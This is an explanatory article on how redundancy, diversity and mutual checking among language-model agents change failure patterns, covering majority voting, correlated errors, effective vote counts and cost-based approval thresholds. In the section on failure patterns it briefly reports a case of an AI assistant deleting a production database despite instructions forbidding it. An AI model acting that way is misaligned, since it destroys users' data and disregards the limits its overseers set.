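# Redundancy, diversity and mutual checking in ensembles of learned agents, and how they change the pattern of failures

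## What redundancy, diversity and mutual checking are, and what they assume

A learned agent is a trained model or policy that makes decisions or produces work, such as a language model that searches the web and edits files, or a driving policy that turns camera images into steering commands. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent by an internal state that holds its memory, the inputs it can receive, the outputs it can produce, and a probabilistic rule that turns the previous state and current input into a new state and an output. Because the rule is probabilistic, the same agent can get a request right once and wrong the next time. An agent's inputs may include other agents' outputs, so an error can pass from one agent to another.

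An ensemble is a set of learned agents whose outputs a system combines, compares or checks against one another. Engineers build ensembles to keep one agent's error from making the whole system fail. They can run several agents where one would be enough (redundancy), choose agents that differ from each other (diversity), or have agents inspect each other's work (mutual checking). Most working systems combine these methods. In practice, engineers need to know which errors the methods remove and which they only average, postpone or make harder to see.

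How well redundancy and mutual checking work depends largely on whether the agents make the same errors. A localised error is one that a single agent makes on a case that the others get right, so comparing answers reveals it. A shared error is one that several agents make on the same case, and if all of them make it in the same way, a comparison shows only agreement. Real ensembles make both kinds of error. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on the same underlying model sorted the speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the rest were shared with at least one of the other two. A majority vote still reached 87.7% accuracy, better than any of the three alone.

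### The three defences among language-model agents

The simplest form of redundancy is to run one language model several times on the same question and keep the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and described it as a "self-ensemble". They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, drew many samples with some randomness so that the reasoning varied, and counted only the final answers. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

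Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do, and voting depends on this being true. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, explains that a vote filters out wrong answers when they are scattered over many values but selects a wrong answer when errors concentrate on it. The second case is fairly common in strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when frontier models missed a question on the American law-school entrance test, they typically chose the same wrong option in all five samples.

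Diversity means asking models that differ, for instance models from different makers. Model Council, a mode of the Researcher agent in Microsoft's Copilot software, sends one question to research agents based on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude at the same time. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. The user therefore sees any disagreement, rather than the result of a vote, and can treat it as a warning.

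For mutual checking, the same product has a mode called Critique, in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before delivery for completeness and for whether key statements have citations. Both modes date from March 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). A reviewing model's verdict is still the opinion of another learned agent, unlike the result of an external check such as running the code or taking a measurement.

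These ideas are much older than language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and taking the majority output as true. Lyons and Vanderkulk later analysed two-out-of-three voting in computer circuits in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. Software engineers then tried separately written versions of one program, and machine-learning researchers learned to combine many classifiers into one. Teams of language-model agents came last, and Tian and colleagues ask whether such teams "merely repackage known techniques like ensemble learning".

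### Five agents and a majority vote

Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, and each is wrong on 10% of tasks. Each task has one right answer and one wrong answer, such as approving or rejecting a change to a program. Suppose also that the agents' errors are independent, meaning that one agent's failure on a task gives no information about whether another agent fails on it.

The majority is wrong when three, four or five agents are wrong. The probability that three particular agents fail while the other two succeed is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.00081, and there are ten ways to pick the three. There are five ways to pick four agents and one way to pick all five, so the majority fails with probability

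10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856.

That is about 0.86% of tasks, compared with 10% for one agent. By the same reasoning, the failure rate for any odd number n of agents, each with error rate q, is the sum of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n.

The full distribution holds more than the headline figure. Over 100,000 tasks, the expected counts are these:

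| Agents wrong | Tasks | Vote | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 5–0 | right |
| 1 | 32,805 | 4–1 | right |
| 2 | 7,290 | 3–2 | right |
| 3 | 810 | 3–2 | wrong |
| 4 | 45 | 4–1 | wrong |
| 5 | 1 | 5–0 | wrong |

On about 40% of tasks, at least one agent errs but the output is still right. If the system reports only the winning answer, nobody sees those errors, which engineers call masking. The output is more likely to be right when the vote is less close. A 3–2 majority is right in 7,290 of 8,100 cases (90%), so on a narrowly split task the five agents are no more reliable than one of them. A 4–1 majority is right more than 99.8% of the time.

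If errors are independent, unanimous votes are even more reliable, with 59,049 right verdicts for each wrong one. But Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user who sees only the votes cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. Confidence in a 5–0 vote should therefore depend on the all-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every member is wrong. Under independence that rate is qⁿ, here one task in 100,000. Shared errors can make it much higher without changing any agent's accuracy.

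### Competence and independence

The five-agent calculation follows the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In its modern form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, the theorem assumes that a group chooses between two alternatives by majority, that each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half (competence), and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows through the odd numbers, and it approaches 1. In the example, the failure rate falls from 10% with one agent to 2.8% with three, 0.86% with five and 0.27% with seven.

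Majority voting increases the error rate when agents are wrong more often than right. Five independent agents that are each wrong on 60% of such two-way tasks produce a majority that is wrong on about 68% of them. When one model answers the same question many times, the result depends on its chance of being right on that question, not on its average accuracy. An agent that is 90% accurate overall may have a chance well under one half on a particular hard question. As *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out, extra sampling does not help on a question where the model favours a wrong answer, because the vote then settles on that answer more firmly.

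Independence is the harder condition to meet. Agents that never communicate can still fail together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out. Secret ballots keep voters from influencing one another, but their votes still correlate if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty concepts. For learned agents, the common cause might be an ambiguous instruction given to all five, or training data they share. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats independence as an idealisation, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that language-model errors often fall on the same cases.

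Treating each common cause separately can make agents' failures independent, but it can also isolate tasks on which the theorem's competence assumption fails. Among tasks that are all ambiguous in the same way, the ambiguity no longer distinguishes one task from another, so what remains of each agent's failures may well be independent chance. But each agent is likely to be wrong more often than right on these tasks, in which case adding agents makes the majority worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes this as a fundamental tension, because a description of the cases detailed enough to make independence believable will nearly always include some cases on which the voters are incompetent. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that very large groups become infallible, in favor of the weaker but more defensible conclusion that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

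The five-agent sum also assumes that the vote count itself never goes wrong. Von Neumann did not allow himself that assumption. If three machines each err independently with probability η and the component that takes the majority errs with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When η is 10%, the error rate is the 2.8% above with a perfect voter and 3.7% with a voter that errs 1% of the time. The error rate never falls below ε, however good the machines are, and von Neumann showed that once ε reaches one sixth, repeating the procedure drives the error rate towards one half, where the output is worthless. A program that tallies yes and no votes has an ε close to zero, but ε is far higher when the voter must read five long reports and decide which of them agree. A system may well give that job to another language model.

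### The failure pattern

Even if the conditions hold and the vote cuts the failure rate from 10% to 0.86%, an engineer needs to know what the remaining failures look like. The failure pattern has four parts: how often failures happen, how many agents fail at once, how serious each failure is and how long it goes unnoticed.

The number of agents that fail at once matters because only those that are still right can object. One wrong agent in a group of five is contradicted by the other four, but if all five are wrong, the system has no internal sign of a problem. The harm a failure does varies at least as much. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, contrast a harmless formatting error with the deletion of files, and they cite a case in which the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade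 it. They average severity only over tasks on which an agent broke a rule, which separates how bad the violations are from how often they happen. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would otherwise look fine on average.

How soon somebody notices a failure depends on whether it leaves a visible trace. A program crash is easy to notice, but an agent can complete its task and still give a wrong answer. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this difficulty in its definition of an anomaly. An ensemble may lengthen the delay, because readers have less reason to recheck a wrong answer that received five votes.

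Developers usually report an agent's quality as its average accuracy, which doesn't measure how many agents fail together, the cost or the delay. It also doesn't determine how often the agent fails once it is part of an ensemble. For example, suppose two agents are both right on 90% of tasks, but one has an independent 10% chance of failing on each run of any task, while the other always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. If an engineer runs each agent five times per task and takes the majority, the first agent's failure rate drops to 0.86%, while the second's stays at 10%.

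Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency separates the two. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. With enough runs, the first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. A high score is useful in a single agent, because its users can learn where it fails and keep it away from those tasks, but it is bad for resampling, because the repeated runs all make the same errors and a vote cannot correct them.

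## Measuring whether agents fail on the same cases

To find out whether agents fail on the same cases, an engineer tests them all on one set of cases, giving each agent the prompts and tools it will have in service, and grades all the answers by the same standard. The engineer records the results in a table with a row for each case and a column for each agent, marking wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. The answers are also worth keeping, because two agents can get the same case wrong in different ways.

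When an agent's answers vary from run to run, one run is not enough to tell a chance error from a consistent one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models five times on each question and compared every run of one model with every run of another, giving 25 pairings per question for each pair of models. Excluding cases that some agents fail to finish creates a separate problem, because it tends to remove the hardest cases, where joint failure is most likely.

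The table yields an error correlation for each pair of agents, an effective number of votes for the ensemble, and the all-wrong rate. These figures can support different conclusions.

### Correlation between two agents

Suppose two agents have error rates p₁ and p₂ and are both wrong on a share p₁₂ of the cases. The correlation of their right/wrong outcomes, which statisticians call the phi coefficient, is

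φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

It is zero when the agents fail together exactly as often as independence predicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turn the formula round to split shared error into two parts:

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two agents each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. A correlation of 0.4 between their errors raises this to 4.6%. The 1% is the product of the two error rates, so it depends only on how accurate the agents are. The rate of shared errors can therefore fall because the agents become more accurate, even if their errors are no more independent.

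Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. They compared the models' yes/no answers with the verdicts of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On average, two models' answers both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, and two probes did so 9.1% of the time. Yet the probes' errors were slightly more correlated (0.28 against 0.25), and nearly all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Pairing probes on models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but only reduced shared error from 9.8% to 8.9%. Engineers should therefore report how often two agents are both wrong as well as how correlated their errors are.

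The correlation φ can also be only moderate when the weaker agent fails on every case the better one fails on. If the two agents err on 10% and 5% of cases, this complete overlap gives a φ of about 0.69, the highest value possible at those error rates.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes turns the average correlation over all pairs, φ̄, into a count of independent agents. For k agents it is

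k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

The formula comes from survey sampling, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) derives it for models using the variance of a sum of votes. If each vote has variance v, the mean of k correlated votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k, while the mean of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number. Five agents with an average correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones.

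Averaging over all pairs can hide clusters of similar models. In *Hidden Clones*, a large family of nearly identical models contributes about one effective vote but still casts one vote per member, so it can outvote several distinct models. The formula also matches only the variance of the vote count, and that variance does not determine how often the majority is wrong.

### What pairs of agents cannot reveal

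Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-wrong rate of three or more agents. The proof compares two ensembles of three agents, which amount to the following tables over four equally common cases:

| Case | Agents wrong in ensemble A | Agents wrong in ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
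| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both ensembles, each agent is wrong on half of the cases and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as expected if errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and both ensembles have three effective votes. But the all-wrong rate is zero in A and 25% in B.

The majority vote, however, does worse in A, where it is wrong on three cases out of four, than in B, where it is wrong on one. A low all-wrong rate means that at least one agent usually has the right answer, but the majority may still outvote it.

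### Outcomes and underlying scores

Some researchers model errors with a hidden score. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), agent j errs on a case when its score Tⱼ falls below a threshold, and the score has a part common to all agents and a part of the agent's own:

Tⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) εⱼ.

Here U and εⱼ are independent and normally distributed, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores. The tetrachoric correlation of two real agents is the value of ρ at which this model matches the observed rate at which they fail together. It is usually larger than φ, because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information. If two agents each err on 10% of cases and their scores correlate at 0.5, both are wrong on about 3.2% of cases, so φ is only 0.25.

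Calculating the effective number of votes requires φ, because each vote is either right or wrong, while the score model requires the tetrachoric correlation. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen mistakenly used φ in the score model. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models had an average φ of 0.53 and an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78. The score model predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.16% with the first value and 2.1% with the second. The observed rate was 32 times the first prediction but only about two and a half times the second.

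### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models from seven families as judges, which classify or grade text in place of human raters. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of three datasets and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

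On the main dataset, each judge was wrong on between 28% and 36% of items. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main dataset's items, barely above the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli predicted for independent judges with the same error profiles.

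All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 29 unanimous items, all nine gave the same wrong label, so the votes showed no sign of the error. On the remaining 22 items that all nine got wrong, the judges split between the two wrong labels.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting each judge's vote by that judge's accuracy raised the combined accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which uses agreement between judges to estimate how often each one makes each kind of error without an answer key, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the three datasets and a fourth test, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. A method that used the correlations between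 judges to set the weights closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

Judges could also fail together because some items are harder for everyone. To account for this, Kohli sorted the items into three bins by how much the 100 people disagreed, estimated each judge's error rates in each bin, and simulated judges voting independently at those rates. This simulation produced the 94%. Accounting for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap with three bins and 13.5% with ten. On the other datasets, ten bins explained up to about a third.

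A second test shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same bin, which keeps the judge's error rate and the effect of the bins but breaks any other link between judges. The average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the original value. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

These tests rule out human disagreement as the main explanation, but not difficulty in general. Items that people find equally clear can differ greatly in how hard they are for language models, and shuffling within a bin also erases that difference. Some of what Kohli counts as further dependence may therefore be difficulty that models share with each other but not with people.

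### The all-wrong rate as a ceiling

Majority votes, routers (which send each case to one model) and cascades (which try a cheap model first and pass doubtful cases to a stronger one) always output an answer that some member gave, so they are wrong whenever every member is wrong. As Chen points out, their accuracy cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate (the share of cases that every member gets wrong), and they can beat the best single agent by at most that agent's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. This limit does not apply to a model that reads the members' drafts and writes a new answer, or to a system that finds the right answer through an external check.

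Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. The best model solved 83.6% of the 330 MATH-500 problems that every model answered, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A rule that selects one model's answer to each problem could therefore have scored at most 94.8%, which is 11.2 percentage points above the best model.

The score model predicted an all-wrong rate below the observed one, at 2.1% with a single average correlation and 2.3% when fitted to every pair's own correlation. Chen attributes the excess to cases that defeat every model at once. If a share π of cases does so, adding agents cannot bring the all-wrong rate below π, but the score model's prediction keeps falling towards zero. Results from random subsets of the 67 models are consistent with this explanation. The prediction matched the observed rate for two models and fell further below it as the subsets grew.

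However, the all-wrong rate is based on only 17 events. Its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the lower end is not far above the predictions. A test on programming problems, with even fewer events, also found more shared failures than predicted. All 18 models failed on five of 63 problems (7.9%), about three times the rate that the score model predicted.

#### A certificate from one graded sample

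Because the ceiling depends on a single rate, an engineer can estimate it before building a router or choosing a voting rule. Chen's certificate works as follows:

1. Grade every agent on n cases drawn at random from the work at hand, and count the cases K on which all of them are wrong.
2. Compute the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for the all-wrong rate. This is the rate at which K or more such cases would turn up in a sample of n with only a small chosen probability, such as 2.5%.
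3. Subtract that limit from one, then subtract the accuracy of the best single agent.

The result is the largest gain any selecting rule could deliver, at the chosen confidence level. With 17 cases out of 330, the lower limit is 3.0%, so the ceiling is at most 97.0%. The gain over the best model is therefore at most 13.4 points, assuming that model's accuracy is known. If that gain would not cover the cost of running the extra models, there is no need to build the system.

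The certificate does not establish whether any rule can achieve the gain. For a mix of easier benchmarks, Chen trained a router on a pool of 15 models, and it captured only about 9% of the possible improvement, with an interval that included zero. An engineer deciding how far to trust a unanimous ensemble also needs the upper end of the interval for the all-wrong rate. On MATH-500 that rate could be as high as 8.1%, and measuring rare joint failures requires much larger samples.

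#### The effect of answer format

The all-wrong rate also depends on the question format. Chen tested models on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, with and without multiple-choice options. The 52 models that took the multiple-choice version never all missed the same question. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions without options, all 18 were wrong on ten of them (12.7%). The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the models in a smaller pool are more likely to all miss the same question. But the 11 models that took both versions also did worse without options, with average accuracy falling from 66% to 51%.

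Guessing probably explains much of the difference. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 18 models guessing independently would all be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. A multiple-choice test can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it will be on tasks with open-ended answers.

A panel of five language models graded the free answers. The all-wrong rate was 3.8% when an answer needed approval from only one judge and 24.1% when it needed approval from all five. Both rates were higher than the multiple-choice rate.

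### Agreement on the same wrong answer

A vote can filter out wrong answers that are scattered but not ones that match, and the right/wrong table does not distinguish the two. Tieman and Markou separate them by considering the cases where at least one of two agents is wrong. The share of these cases on which both agents give the same wrong answer exactly equals the share on which both are wrong, multiplied by the share of those both-wrong cases on which their answers match.

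*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed, so an ensemble of the best models available is likely to share more errors. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors in a task less like an exam, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

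Random choice sets the expected agreement on wrong answers too low, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. Tieman and Markou correct for it by using all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The correction helps in deciding whether two models are unusually alike. It is less useful for judging the risk to an ensemble, because a vote fails when the models choose the same tempting wrong option, and the correction subtracts that shared error.

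In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that models missed, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the ensemble would have looked excellent if judged only by how often every model was wrong. Yet the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the weak models shared their mistakes and outvoted the strong ones.

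### Shared errors without an answer key

All of these measurements require correct answers, which engineers often lack for the cases that agents meet in use. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute that uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. If two agents are asked about each claim separately and both accept both claims, they must share an error, and the engineer can count it without knowing which claim is false.

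The count gives a lower limit on shared error. Suppose two agents judge 100 pairs of claims, each containing one true claim and one false one. Both agents accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The method detects only those six. In the other four, at least one agent accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the method can't distinguish from a confident correct answer.

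On three of the datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the pairs on which two models accepted a common claim contained a shared error. The method could certify between 2% and 11% without labels. A low count is therefore weak evidence that agents share few errors, especially for agents whose training has made them consistent, because they rarely contradict themselves even when wrong.

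### Hard cases and wrong labels

These studies may exaggerate how alike the agents are, because some of the agreement could come from cases that are hard for every agent or from mistakes in the answer key. These two causes have very different consequences for an ensemble.

Variation in difficulty between cases is enough to make separately built systems fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software in the 1980s, and these shared failures still harm an ensemble even when difficulty explains them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) demonstrates this with questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model to the same question varied independently around that model's average answer, as the theory of averaging requires, but the average itself was often far off. Measured over all the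 questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two answers from different models at 0.591. Thirty answers from a single model were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65. Averaging teams of thirty reduced the typical error by only 1.7%.

The difficulty of a case affects which remedy will work. If agents fail together because the case lacks necessary information or is too hard for any current model, replacing one agent with another will not help much.

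Wrong labels are a more serious problem for the measurements, because they make correct answers look like shared errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 benchmark items with 114 models. They inspected by hand the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the answer key. None was a real shared error, since the key was wrong in 22 cases and the choice was a matter of taste in the other five.

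The conditions favoured that result, however. Most of the items offered only two options, and the panel had more than 100 generative models, some of them very weak. A few of those models will guess right on a question that is merely hard, so an item that all of them get wrong probably has a bad label. This reasoning doesn't apply to small ensembles or free-form answers.

Bad labels affect other studies to different degrees. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answer key as suspect, and removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Bad labels are a bigger concern for Kohli's results, because the study used sentence pairs that people read differently, and the majority label may be a preference rather than a fact. Kohli repeated the study on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers, and found 1.99 effective votes and a panel error rate of 7.3%. But Land and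 Bikel's method flags 86 of the 2,652 RewardBench items they examined, about 3%, so bad labels could account for a good part of the shared errors there too.

Chen's mathematics result depends on automatic matching of final answers, and a faulty answer key or an overly strict match would look like a joint failure. An earlier version of the grader underrated one model by 26 percentage points before Chen corrected it. If only ten of the 17 problems that every model got wrong were genuine failures, the joint failure rate would be 3.0%, and much of the excess over the prediction would disappear. The programming test is less vulnerable to grading errors because Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader, but its result rests on five joint failures.

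Land and Bikel's method can help an engineer find bad labels from the right/wrong table itself. It looks for items on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the key. Of the 200 items it ranked as most likely to be mislabelled, 95% were. But a misconception shared by the strongest models produces the same pattern. The method flagged six GPQA-Diamond questions on which weak models answered almost at random and strong models converged on one plausible option that the expert key marks as wrong. Automatically deleting every flagged item could therefore remove the shared errors that the engineer most needs to find.

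The cases that every agent gets wrong are usually few enough for a person to read. Manrique and colleagues read the five questions that all 15 models missed. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested point of doctrine, and one referred to a document that the prompt did not include. A missing document is a flaw in an exam, but users also send requests without the documents they refer to, and every agent that receives such a request lacks the same information.

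## Choosing how many agents to run and how to combine their answers

Once an engineer knows how often the agents fail together, they next choose how many agents to run and a rule for combining the answers into one output. Many ensembles make screening decisions, such as whether to merge a change to a program. A false acceptance lets a bad change through, and a false rejection blocks a good one. The two errors are rarely equally harmful.

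### Rules for yes-or-no decisions

The simplest rule is to run only the best agent and use its answer. This suppresses neither kind of error, but it is the baseline an ensemble has to beat, and a majority vote can fall short of it even when the agents' errors are independent. Suppose one agent is right on 95% of tasks with two possible answers, and two others are each right on 75%. The weaker agents correct the strong one on 2.8% of tasks but wrongly outvote it on 5.9%, so the majority is right on only 91.9%. The vote would help only if each weaker agent were right more than 81% of the time.

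Unequal weights can prevent this loss. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that the best weight for an independent voter is the logarithm of its odds of being right. Here the strong agent gets a weight of 2.9 and the other two get 1.1 each, so the weighted vote always follows the strong agent, and running the other two wastes money.

When the agents are about equally good, the engineer can choose how many approvals to require. A k-of-n rule accepts a change if at least k of the n agents approve it. Majority voting, unanimity (k = n) and acceptance on a single approval (k = 1) are special cases. The table shows how each possible rule performs with five agents that each wrongly reject 10% of good changes and wrongly approve 10% of bad ones. The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.6 between the agents' underlying scores.

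| Approvals required | Bad accepted, independent | Good rejected, independent | Bad accepted, correlated | Good rejected, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% | 26.7% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 1.1% | 26.7% |

Requiring unanimous approval reduces false acceptances but causes many false rejections, while requiring only one approval does the reverse. Correlation between the agents' scores weakens the protection each rule gives. Five independent agents would all approve a bad change once in 100,000 cases, but the correlated agents do so about once in 95. With correlated scores, majority voting is the only one of these rules that makes both errors rarer than they are with a single agent.

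The effect of a fixed approval requirement also changes as the committee grows. If twenty independent agents each approve 90% of good changes, they will unanimously approve only 12% of them. An engineer who adds agents should keep the required fraction of approvals constant, rather than the required number.

### The limit of an unlimited majority

Haifeng Li and Mo Hai calculate the error that remains when an unlimited number of equally accurate agents vote by majority in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They use the hidden-score model described earlier, in which √ρ U is the part of the score common to all agents. An agent with accuracy p errs when its score is below −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

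On any one case U has a single value, and the agents then differ only in their own parts, which are independent. In a very large committee, the share of agents that err is therefore the same as one agent's chance of erring at that value of U. That chance exceeds one half exactly when √ρ U lies below the threshold, and then the majority is wrong. Since U is normally distributed, this happens with probability

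Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

For p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and √ρ is 0.775. Their ratio is 1.65, so the error rate with an unlimited number of agents is Φ(−1.65), or about 4.9%. A single agent errs on 10% of cases, a vote among three on 7.3%, and a vote among five on 6.5%. Going from one agent to three therefore brings more than half of the improvement that voting can give.

Using φ, which is only 0.32 in this example, in place of the score correlation would give 1.2% instead of 4.9%.

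### Choosing the threshold by cost

To compare thresholds, Li and Hai add the false rejection rate to κ times the false acceptance rate. κ is the ratio of bad cases to good ones, multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance relative to that of a false rejection. If one change in five is bad, and merging a bad change does 16 times as much harm as blocking a good one, κ is (0.2 / 0.8) × 16 = 4.

With this κ, an engineer who believes that the five agents are independent would choose a simple majority, expecting a loss of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for requiring four approvals. If the agents' scores actually have a correlation of 0.6, the majority's loss is 0.32, and requiring four approvals is better, with a loss of 0.25. Requiring all five gives a loss of 0.31. Raising κ never makes the best rule less strict, whatever the correlation.

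Li and Hai tested the method on 28 language models and four screening tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking worked solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model judged every item once with sampling randomness turned off and three times with it on, producing 174,384 votes. Repeated samples from one model had a median score correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority vote of three samples reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. Open-weight models from different families correlated at about 0.6 on average. Pairs from the same family were not measurably more alike once Li and Hai adjusted for the models' capability.

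The near-total correlation within a model may be partly due to the prompt, which required a one-word verdict. When five of the models reasoned before giving a verdict on the fact-checking task, the correlation between samples from the same model fell to 0.80 on bad cases, with a wide interval from 0.60 to 0.98.

Li and Hai then estimated error rates and correlations on half the items, used them to choose thresholds for random committees, and measured the loss on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Thresholds that accounted for costs but assumed independence reduced it to 52.50, and also accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77. The total reduction was 15.7%, and about 82% of it came from cost-sensitive thresholds, so an engineer should settle the costs first. Modelling the correlations is a refinement, although it changed the chosen threshold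 in about 41% of cases.

Committees of samples from one model gained 2.0% from better thresholds, while committees that included different models gained 19.9%. Increasing the size of random committees from three judges to 25 reduced the loss on three of the tasks but raised it from 0.895 to 0.921 on mathematics. Many of the small models did little better than chance on mathematics, so they lacked the competence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

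Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a nearly unanimous vote. This happens when agents' errors correlate more strongly on bad cases than on good ones, for example because a bad answer repeats a popular misconception. Good answers then tend to draw one or two stray objections, while all the agents approve the misconception. In one of Li and Hai's examples with nine agents, eight approvals are a better sign of quality than nine. Some pairs of models they tested showed stronger correlation on bad cases, so a careful engineer would check how often unanimous approvals are wrong before treating them as the safest.

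### Plurality over open answers

When a task has no fixed set of answers to choose from, as with a calculation, the usual rule is plurality voting, which picks the most common answer even if it has less than half of the votes. A right answer with 30% of the votes can win if the wrong votes are split among many different answers. As the number of copies of one model grows, the result settles on the model's most frequent answer to that question, whether or not that answer is right.

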